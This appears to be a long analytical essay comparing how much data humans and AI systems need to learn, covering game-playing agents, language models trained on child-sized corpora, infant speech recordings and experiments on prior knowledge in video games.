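1. DeepMind trained 12 agents at once, and each agent's learning system processed about 50,000 steps a second. It used all its data twice, so about 25,000 of those steps were new.
2. A step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average. Each agent therefore gained about 9,200 seconds of experience every second.
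3. Training lasted 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds. For 12 agents, this comes to about 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 13,300 years.

Knoche's figure is probably about right, based on a rough estimate from an earlier version of the program. Each agent in that version experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days, with half as many chips, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). Scaling this up to 44 days, twice the chips and 12 agents gives about 15,000 years.

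That figure is the total for all twelve agents, each of which had about 1,100 years of experience. Only three of them went on to play against people. Knoche notes that a person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year of play.

### Do games against yourself count?

AlphaZero saw no human games. If we count only what a learner takes from the outside world, it needed almost no samples, just the rules, and was far more efficient than any grandmaster. This way of counting has some merit, because self-play adds no information about chess that the rules didn't already contain. It works out their consequences, much as Gauss worked out the orbit of Ceres from laws he already had, so the 44 million games could be counted as computation instead of data.

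Byrnes disagrees. He imagines being told that AlphaZero needed only 100 games to learn the rules and could just as well have simulated the other 39,999,900 internally. This is plausible, since later agents did learn a model of a game and practise inside it. Byrnes says he would find the claim interesting but would still consider the 40 million games a very important fact about the system.

People also practise in their heads. A chess player who thinks "if I take the knight, she takes my rook" is examining positions that never appear on the board, and a count of the player's games leaves these out. At one position a second, six hours a day for twenty years, a player would examine about 160 million positions. If a game of Go lasts 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's first run involved about 1.6 trillion simulations, ten thousand times as many. The brain may also run a great many fast simulations unconsciously,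 which would narrow the gap, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

He also points out that someone playing chess in their head pays little attention to their surroundings, so imagined experience mostly takes the place of real experience. A person has to fit both into their waking hours, while a computer can add a thousand years of practice to its experience of the outside world.

Which count to use depends on its purpose. For someone with plenty of computers but little data, the relevant count is the amount of contact with the outside world. Real driving is slow and crashes are harmful, so a car that could practise in simulation would be very valuable even if it needed centuries of practice. But for judging how well an algorithm learns from each experience, as Byrnes wants to do, excluding the self-played games would leave out nearly all of the learning. By his count, AlphaZero learned little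 from each game and made up for it by playing games quickly.

### What happened at human level

Games are a good way to test whether human ability is a special threshold for machines, because they have precise ratings and a long record. If it were, we might expect machines to stall when they reached human level, or to leap ahead once they passed it.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. A 1957 program had a rating of perhaps 800, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any human had achieved. (Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall.) For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30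 years, ending in 2017. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives between 33 and 38 years, ending in 1994.

Chess programs kept improving after 2006, and by 2020 the best had a rating of 3,558. They gained about 47 points a year after passing the human record, compared with 43 a year before. The early ratings are rough guesses, so the close match is partly luck, but there is no sign that progress stalled or jumped at the human record. Draughts did reach a kind of limit in 2007, when researchers worked out how either side can always force a draw, but that limit comes from the game rather than from human ability.

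*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* says its author had expected machines to progress quickly from the level of the worst human to that of the best, but found Grace's chess data convincing evidence against this.

Go is a less clear case. AlphaGo's rating rose by about 600 points in the five months between its matches with the European champion and with Lee Sedol, and a later version was more than 1,100 points stronger still. But a new method caused this rapid improvement, which began below the level of the best humans and continued above it. The time programs took to cross the human range also depends on where that range is taken to start. The difference between a beginner and a champion is largely practice. The program Zen was already better than the vast majority of hobbyists by 2011, so programs went from strong amateur to champion level in only about five years.

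A program can go from beginner to superhuman play in a day or two of training. AlphaGo Zero played greedily, like a human beginner, after 3 hours, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly throughout training.

Human level might matter in one way, as a limit on imitation. The same team trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. A system that learns only by copying people may well slow down as it approaches their level, because it has nobody better to copy.

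### Losing to an amateur's trick

These ratings measure how well a program does against ordinary opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that also learned by self-play. The attacking program learned a strategy in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, loosely surrounds the ring, and eventually captures it. KataGo doesn't react to the danger until it is too late, although a decent amateur would see it coming.

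A human can use this method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it and beat both KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, while they were examining 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which top professionals normally can't beat either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the same person won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, a handicap meant for much weaker players.

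KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained a new attacker that won 56% of games against the improved version when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. The original attack had won more often, so the extra training helped, but it had not removed the weakness.

Millions of games left this weakness because in self-play both sides have the same blind spot. If neither player ever tries to capture a ring, the training games contain no examples of it, and playing more of them won't help. Searching ahead doesn't reliably help either, because the capture may come dozens of moves later, and until then the network keeps rating the position as safe.

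DeepMind had anticipated this problem in StarCraft, where strategies often beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. But Vinyals and colleagues note that their anonymous online matches didn't test whether a person could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

The attacks also show that people and these programs learn differently from a loss. A professional who lost to the ring trick would probably study the game and not fall for it again. KataGo is superhuman at Go, but its weights don't change when it plays, so its in-task efficiency from one game to the next is zero and it will keep falling for the same trick.

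### One method, three separate players

AlphaZero, sometimes described as a general game player, has a fairly general learning method. DeepMind used the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go. But it trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) observes, a network trained for chess can't play Go well. By Legg and Hutter's measure, each trained player would score very low because, like Deep Blue, it can play only one game well.

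The method requires exact rules, so that the program can simulate the result of any move, and a clear winner at the end. Few jobs meet either condition. AlphaStar, which didn't use the rules to search ahead, needed nearly a million human games to get started.

AlphaZero also doesn't get better at learning when it moves from one kind of game to another. A chess master who takes up shogi already knows how to look ahead and why an exposed king is in danger. AlphaZero started shogi with random weights and played another 24 million games.

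## A child and a language model learning a language

A chess program can generate unlimited games to learn from by playing itself, because it needs only the rules. English has no comparable set of rules, so a child and a language model both have to learn it from what other people have said or written. The model gets vastly more of this material than the child does.

### How many words each one gets

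The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, assume a round figure of 100 million words heard by a child by the age of 13. Earlier recordings of families with young children suggested a few million adult words a year, or tens of millions by the age of 12. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) found more talk in eight American homes. The children heard 2,670 to 3,806 words an hour during spells of continuous speech, and one girl's home supplied roughly 10 million tokens a year, which would add up to about 130 million by the age of 13.

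Patel assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, and estimates a total of about 200 million tokens by adulthood. That total requires 100,000 waking hours, or about 18 years.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. Scout's total is 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person. His ratio of nearly a million would require a model trained on close to 200 trillion tokens. He says the leading models use tens to hundreds of trillions, so a ratio of a million is near the top of the range his figures imply.

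These ratios compare amounts of text, but the two learners also learn different things. A leading model can read dozens of languages and knows a lot of case law and organic chemistry. By 2022, language models could already guess the next word of ordinary text better than people can. Some of those trillions of tokens therefore go toward knowledge that no thirteen-year-old has. Nobody knows how many, but the ratio of a million overstates the difference in efficiency.

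### Patel's case for a different curve

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel considers three explanations for the gap that don't assume people learn better: children may receive far more data through their senses than a word count includes, evolution may have done most of the training in advance, or the brain may need less data because it is larger than any model. He rejects all three and concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether". A scaling curve describes how a model's errors fall as its size and data grow, so he means that enlarging today's models would never make them learn from as little data as a person does. He adds that evolution couldn't explain why a model needs so much data for each further skill after pretraining.

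### What the senses add

In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the largest language models. He assumed that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. A training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, is 20 terabytes.

LeCun's rate for each fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres, or 10 bits per fibre, compared with LeCun's 80. Both eyes also see much the same scene, so the second one adds perhaps 20% to the total. With these corrections, a 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes.

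Text corpora have grown since LeCun's estimate. Forty trillion tokens contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of information, if each token carries 4 bits after predictable content is removed. The child still receives 15 times as many bits, and hearing, touch and the sense of movement might double that ratio. But this calculation removes redundancy from the text while leaving most of it in the visual data, even though a child may look at the same kitchen for hours. It also leaves out the images and video used to train many current models.

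Patel counts the same stream in tokens, the units used by models that process pictures and sound, and gets tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens is roughly a hundred to a few thousand times as large. So depending on the unit, the child has 15 times as much data as the model or perhaps a thousandth as much.

Patel's better reply doesn't depend on units. People born blind miss at least half of those bits, and by some estimates over 99%, yet they are as intelligent as anyone else. Deafblind people can do without hearing as well. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned English by touch and earned a university degree.

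The intelligence of blind people is strong evidence that human intelligence doesn't depend on the volume of sensory data. It is weaker evidence that the senses don't matter, because nobody grows up without any of them. A blind child still picks up a cup, drops it and hears someone say "cup", and a few bits from touch might be more useful than a billion from vision. A model trained only on text can learn what a cup is only from the words that appear near "cup".

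Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but he doesn't give a count, and a child who grows up among fluent signers gets plenty of language. Deaf children without early access to sign language often have lasting trouble with grammar. Exposure to language seems much harder to replace than sight when learning a language.

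### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, which makes the whole genome about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte for each letter.) Only 1 or 2% of it codes for proteins. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so even if the entire genome were used to describe them, it would have less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each.

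The weights of a leading language model take up terabytes. Patel is clearly right that evolution can't have passed down anything comparable, and that a child must form most of the connections in its brain after conception, many of them through experience. He thinks evolution supplied something more like the settings of a training run, together with its loss functions, which define what the learner tries to get right. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were the more important discovery. In a person they would include drives such as hunger, curiosity and an interest in other people.

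But the size of the genome doesn't limit how much data a prior can save, because a short description can rule out an enormous number of possibilities. For example, it takes one sentence to say that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. An image-recognition network with this assumption built in doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner of a photograph. In the bound for a learner with a finite set of rules, the saving depends on how many rules the prior excludes, and a few lines of code can exclude nearly all of them.

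The human genome's 750 megabytes are too few to specify the strength of every connection in a brain, but they are plenty for its basic architecture, its drives and its rules for changing connections. We therefore can't infer from the genome's size how much of a child's speed at learning language is inherited. Linguists have disagreed for decades about whether children inherit anything specific to grammar.

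### Would a bigger model need less text?

Larger language models learn more from each token, and the brain may well be larger than any of them. Patel compares 100 trillion synapses in the brain with roughly 5 trillion parameters (adjustable weights) in a leading model, counting each synapse as one parameter. How much less data would a model need if it were 20 times as large, or larger?

The best-known formula comes from a paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), which introduced a model named Chinchilla:

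L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β from several hundred training runs.

1. The computation that training takes is proportional to N × D. Suppose a developer has chosen N and D to get the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.
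2. Raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% leaves the computation unchanged. It reduces A/N^α by α percent and raises B/D^β by β percent. At the best choice these changes cancel, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
3. A/N^α is therefore β/α times as large as B/D^β, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Now let N grow without limit. A/N^α vanishes, so B/D^β can grow to (1 + β/α) times its old value without any change in the loss.
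5. D can then shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With Chinchilla's original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a model of unlimited size would need about 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in the fit and corrected the exponents to roughly 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the factor to about 7. The gap between people and models is tens of thousands of times larger than that. A model 20 times as large, Patel's figure for the brain, would need about a quarter of the data and about five times as much computation to train.

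Patel's claim that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result is true of constants close to these, but the factor depends heavily on the exponents. If α and β were both 0.1, unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

The derivation also assumes that the formula holds far outside the range of models it was fitted to. Those models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A child's 130 million tokens is nearly 40 times less than the smallest of those amounts, and the brain has several thousand times more synapses than the largest model had parameters. If we apply the corrected formula to a model of unlimited size trained on 130 million tokens, it gives a loss of about 4, which is equivalent to choosing at random among nearly 60 equally likely tokens. For a trillion-parameter model trained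 on 15 trillion tokens, the equivalent is about seven tokens.

I wouldn't trust the 60 much. The formula describes one kind of network, trained on roughly one pass through fresh web text. With so little text, a developer would train on it many times and take steps to stop the network from memorising it, and the best model size would change. The formula also treats the effects of model size and data as separate terms added together, so it can't represent a very large model that uses scarce data differently from small ones.

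Within those limits, Patel is right that size alone won't close the gap. But his conclusion that people are on another curve is less dramatic than it sounds, because a better prior, a different training method or more informative data would each change B and β and so put a learner on a different curve. We can't tell from the formula which of these people have.

### Training on a child's budget

The BabyLM competition tests what language models learn from about as many words as a child hears. Its main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. Entrants may train on their text about ten times over, so a model in the main track can read about a billion words, counting repeats. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, the rules don't limit computation, so entrants can use as much as they like on each word.

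Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report the results of the 2025 competition, which attracted 32 models. The language tests included:

- BLiMP, which checks whether a model finds "the cats sleep" more probable than "the cats sleeps", across many points of grammar
- EWoK, which checks whether it uses context to judge which of two statements about the everyday world is more plausible
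- entity tracking, in which it has to work out what a box contains after someone has moved several objects
- seven tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, for which the model gets extra training

The average scores on the language tests were as follows.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, with ordinary training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
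| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, in its best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry in the 2025 competition | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. Trained on 10 million words, it did better than GPT-2 trained on 100 million. At this scale, a better design and training method can help more than a tenfold increase in text. The 2025 entries made little progress, and with 100 million words none of them beat GPT-BERT.

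Language models can learn grammar from as many words as a child hears. Some of the 2025 models trained on 100 million words matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. In May 2026 the best English score in the main track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), while individual people give the expected answer about 89% of the time. These networks had no built-in grammar, so their success is evidence against the idea that a learner needs built-in grammar to acquire most of these rules. Wilcox (2025) accepts that networks can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of data, but points out that they don't yet learn them in a way that a child plausibly could.

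The networks did much worse on meaning. On EWoK they scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and on the GLUE tasks they all scored below both people and the large Llama model. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study of whether such models detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

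An even larger difference appeared when the organisers tried to replace the extra training for GLUE with prompts that posed each task without worked examples. They concluded that models trained on so little text don't reliably learn from a prompt. Earlier work had found that the internal circuits for doing so form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least a dozen times what Patel's adult has heard. A child can learn a card game from one explanation. Large language models can now do similar things, but with current methods they need billions of tokens to acquire the in-task efficiency that a child has after a few million words.

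Many entrants arranged their text from easy to hard, on the theory that children benefit from hearing simple speech first. This was the most popular idea in 2025, as in earlier years, but the best results again came from changes to the network or its training method. This is some evidence against the view that children learn quickly because of a well-chosen curriculum, although sorting sentences by difficulty is a crude imitation of a parent who responds to what a child says.

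For 2026 the organisers kept both word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The scoring changed, so the totals aren't comparable with those of 2025. They now average nine measures, two of which compare models with people, one on reading times and the other on the order in which they learn words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word track on 8 September with 42.25. *URCHIN* (2026) lists 40.73 for the organisers' GPT-2, which was trained on 100 million words, so a model again outscored GPT-2 with a tenth of the words.

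That total of 42.25 also combines very uneven abilities. Among the leading models that Yang and colleagues compare, BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%. Scores on a test of everyday physical knowledge ranged from 36% to 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. Entity tracking scores ranged from 17% to 29%, and the 2025 version of that test offered five possible answers.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, raised their score in the multilingual track by 11 points and took first place at the time. They used a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, and they had a large language model summarise and translate the English training text. The text their network read was within the word limit, but the limit doesn't count the text that the large language model had learned from, which was far more than any child hears. One could defend this method because children also learn from adults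 who condense what they know, but it makes the word count a poor measure of how much data the result required.

*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) quotes the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who says that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, he says, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". The BabyLM results mostly support him. Newer designs learn much more grammar than GPT-2 did from the same text, but they lack a toddler's understanding of what the sentences are about.

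### A thousand days of household speech

Babies have to find the words in a stream of sound, while BabyLM's networks start with text that is already divided into words. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes an attempt to record that stream with cameras and microphones that ran 12 to 14 hours a day in 15 American homes. The project followed 17 infants and collected about 1.18 million hours of sound and video.

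In a study published in *Science* in November 2026, Raviv and colleagues trained a separate network on the speech around each of eight children. The transcripts contained about 6 million to 27 million words per child. Each network began with random weights and received the speech day by day, in its original order. One part of each network learned to sort 20-millisecond slices of sound into 512 types, and another learned to predict the next type from the ones before it. Every week, the researchers tested each network on speech from the following week. They counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted at least 90% of its length 15 times.

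The network for a girl referred to as Coral had learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 sounds of English after about 15 months of simulated time. By 24 months it had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a checklist that parents use to report what a child understands. Across the eight children, the dates when the network and the child reached milestones, such as learning half the checklist, differed by an average of 22 days.

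The number of words Coral's network learned depended heavily on how much speech it received. With 10% of her daily recordings, it learned none of the listed words by 24 months, and with 30% it learned 80. With 70%, it learned about 90% as many as with the full recordings.

Even with the full recordings, a single pass wasn't enough to train the network. Raviv and colleagues had to add replay, in which the network trained again at the end of each day on samples of earlier speech, mostly from recent days. It needed 25 to 30 exposures in total to each day's speech, so Coral's network processed hundreds of millions of words to learn from perhaps 15 million.

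Brains replay recent experience during sleep, but nobody knows whether an infant's brain replays it anything like 25 times. The BabyLM organisers limit entrants to about ten passes over the training data because they consider dozens of repeated exposures implausible for a child. Byrnes insists on counting AlphaZero's games against itself, so he would presumably count these repeats too.

The close match with each child's progress is less impressive because the researchers used the child's own record to adjust each network's amount of replay, rate of updates and onset of word learning. Antipov (2026) writes in the Russian news report *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* that with identical settings the networks learned at almost the same pace, even though the children did not. The study provides stronger evidence that ordinary household speech contains enough information to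 pick out sounds and words than it does about why one child talks before another.

The researchers also made the task easier by turning the transcripts into synthetic speech, without background noise or people talking over each other. The networks learned only what words sound like. Coral could presumably fetch a cup when asked, but her network had no way to connect the sound of the word with the object.

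Scientific American describes an earlier experiment on that connection at New York University. Researchers trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with the words spoken around him, and it learned to match some words with what they refer to. Brenden Lake, the senior author, thinks that current models get much more input than they need to make useful generalisations. Together, the two studies cover the sounds of words and a few of their meanings, but neither network could hold a conversation.

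### Getting more from the same text

Reading the same text up to four times is only the simplest way to get more out of it.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes advantage of the fact that different documents often express the same idea:

1. Search the corpus for pairs of documents with similar content.
2. Train a language model to write one document of a pair when given the other. To do this well, it has to work out what the first document is about and then express it in a different way.
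3. Run that model over the whole corpus to produce new documents, and mix these into the training text.

The researchers tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion training tokens. These models answered questions better than models trained only on repeats of the original text. The improvement was up to 60% of what 20 times as much real text would have given. If accuracy rises by a similar amount each time the text doubles, which is only a rough rule, that is equivalent to about six times as much text. The method requires the developer to search the corpus, train an extra model and use it to write a great many documents.

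Lee and colleagues' training on cellular-automaton patterns takes much less computation, since the patterns add very little to a normal training run. Their network learned text up to 1.6 times as fast and ended with up to 6% lower perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. The researchers discarded patterns that a file-compression program could shrink too easily or hardly at all, because those were either trivial or close to noise. When they reset the network's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, most of the advantage disappeared. The network had apparently learned a general way to infer the rule behind a sequence from earlier tokens.

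A cellular automaton takes only a few lines of code, so this also shows, on a small scale, that a very short description can produce a useful prior. That makes it more plausible that 750 megabytes of DNA could give a child a large head start, though a child would need one much larger than a factor of 1.6.

If all these savings multiplied (4 for repetition, 6 for synthetic documents, 1.6 for automata and 7 for a model of unlimited size), they would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 270. Nobody has combined them, and they very likely overlap, since each partly makes up for too little variety in the text. Even after a 270-fold reduction, Llama 4 Scout's corpus would be more than 700 times the size of Patel's 200 million tokens. Knowledge that people don't have may account for some of the remaining gap, and priors and better learning methods may account for the rest, but no experiment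 has separated their effects.

### Faster progress in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The evaluation group METR used this record to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. This looks like a sign that models have begun to learn more from their data.

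Larger training runs alone are an unlikely explanation, so something else probably improved too. In the Chinchilla formula, halving B/D^β takes between 6.5 and 12 times as much text, depending on the fit, and each further halving multiplies the amount by the same factor again, so progress from scale should slow down.

The lower loss may have had causes other than better sample efficiency. A training method that needs less computation per token lets a developer train a larger model or use more text with the same total computation, which lowers the loss even if the model learns no more from each token. A training mix with more good code would also lower the loss without changing how the model learns, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code.

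Patel, writing five months earlier, thought that most recent progress had come from more and better data. His evidence was that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't copy details of the training method that way. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a rival could also discover similar methods independently. To find out whether the models of late 2026 use data better, someone would have to train the old and new designs on the same text, with the same number of passes, and compare their losses.

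## Video games and driving: how much prior knowledge people bring

Researchers can redraw a video game's screen until a player's knowledge of the world no longer applies. This comes closer to erasing prior knowledge than is possible with language, because nobody can remove what a child knows before it hears its first words.

### A game without familiar objects

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game to measure how much prior knowledge helps players. The player steers a figure up ladders and across platforms, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The researchers didn't tell players the goal. They then made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same structure and shortest route, and paid 120 new people to play each one.

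| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures that resemble platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
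| Decoy blocks surround the blocks that stand for objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

The researchers turned the game on its side in one further version, so that things fell sideways, and reversed the arrow keys in another. Players took about 3 minutes on each.

When the objects became plain blocks, players could no longer tell a key from a spike. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so with blocks. They still headed for the blocks, because these stood out from the background and looked worth investigating. Decoys removed that clue, and players took nearly twice as long to finish. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as that distinct things are worth exploring and that similar things behave alike, help more than specific knowledge about keys and ladders.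 Infants also seem to acquire these general assumptions first. They have a basic notion of an object by about two months, but do not recognise particular objects quickly until around 18 to 24 months.

The 20-minute average for the hardest version probably overstates how well people did. So many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the route.

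Even these players still had prior knowledge. They knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves the figure left, and they could assume that a game has a goal. Dubey and colleagues made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. Although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times, they found this one extremely hard to finish.

To check that the new versions weren't simply harder to look at, the researchers tested a learning program on a smaller game of the same kind, because the full game was too difficult for it. The program gave itself a curiosity reward for reaching situations it had failed to predict. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could bear weight did not significantly affect its performance, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar. Its network treated a pattern the same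 way wherever it appeared on the screen, so the program also had a prior that this last change disrupted.

People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, while the program needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Hiding all the visual cues made people 11 times slower at the larger game. If it slowed them as much at the small one, they would need about 33,000 actions. The program would need between 4 and 8 million, so people would still be 120 to 240 times as efficient. The cues therefore account for a factor of about ten in the gap, and the assumptions that players kept must account for some of the rest. The experiment can't show how much, because nobody can remove those assumptions from the players.

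Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program the same assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, ran the converse experiment. They gave a program called EMPA some of the assumptions that people bring to a game, and compared it with 300 people on 90 games in the style of the old Atari console. Plain coloured blocks stood for the objects, so neither the people nor the program could guess what anything was from its appearance. EMPA works in three parts:

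1. It builds a theory of the game. A theory says how each kind of object moves (at random, say, or in pursuit of another object), what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player wins or loses. EMPA raises the probability of theories that predict what it has observed and lowers that of the others.
2. It explores by making plans to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch.
3. It uses the most probable theory to simulate what its actions would do, and picks a promising sequence. It gives itself credit for partial progress, such as moving closer to something it needs.

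The researchers measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

By this measure, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and ahead of them on roughly two thirds. Double DQN, a standard deep-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, where the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve the first two and never solved the others. Part of this difference arises because Double DQN starts by pressing buttons at random and is still doing so after 1,000 actions, by which point people had usually finished the game.

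EMPA had a great deal built in. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas a person sees a picture. It also wrote its theories in a simplified form of the Video Game Description Language, the language the games are written in, so the true rules of a game were almost always among the theories it could consider.

Ten kinds of object still allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, or about 125 bits. With the same 5% allowances as before, the bound for a learner that keeps any rule consistent with its data is about 1,800 samples. A learner that could halve the remaining possibilities with every observation would need only 125. People and EMPA usually fell between the two, taking several hundred steps. The comparison is rough, because successive moments of a game aren't independent samples and one step may reveal several things at once. But it suggests that with a prior like EMPA's,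 learning a game in minutes doesn't require an exotic learning method.

EMPA needed more than a good set of theories. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with random actions, it failed at many games. It also failed more often when they removed its aids to planning. Its designers had given it knowledge of what to try as well as how games work.

Most of the credit for EMPA's speed therefore belongs to its designers. A commenter under Knoche's essay argued that the result wasn't evidence about deep learning because EMPA doesn't use it. Another replied that this was why the result mattered, because an ordinary inference method with informative priors had matched people, so human speed may come from priors too. The second commenter is right that priors can be enough, but EMPA's prior fitted these 90 games closely, while a person's has to cover the whole world. If people learn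 as fast from a much larger set of possibilities, they may also have a better way of learning. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work in a world that fits the program's assumptions less well. For example, EMPA assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, but people can learn when that isn't so.

### Practising inside a learned world

EMPA's designers gave it the parts from which to build a simulator. Other programs have to learn one from experience. A world model is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions, and a program can use it to plan or to practise. A typical program repeats four steps:

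1. It acts in the real environment and records what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. It trains a network to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action.
3. It tries out actions inside this network, and learns to favour those that lead to high predicted rewards.
4. It goes back to the real environment with its improved behaviour, and uses the new recordings to correct the model.

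*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program of this type that searches ahead like AlphaGo Zero but has to learn the rules it searches with. It also uses its current model to re-estimate how promising each situation in its old recordings was, so it can learn from the same moment of play repeatedly.

The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games and allowed it 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. They converted its results to a scale on which random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1:

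(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The mean was 2.43 and the median 1.29, and the program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. The median is the better summary because three games, Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix, account for more than half of the mean. The program scored between 7 and 14 on this scale in those games.

In Private Eye it scored 99.8 points, against 69,571 for the human player and 24.9 for random play. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side, it scored zero. Knoche counts nine games in which the human player beat every program that Wang and colleagues list. Most of these games involve long searches or mazes with few rewards along the way, while the programs won easily mostly in fast games that reward quick reactions.

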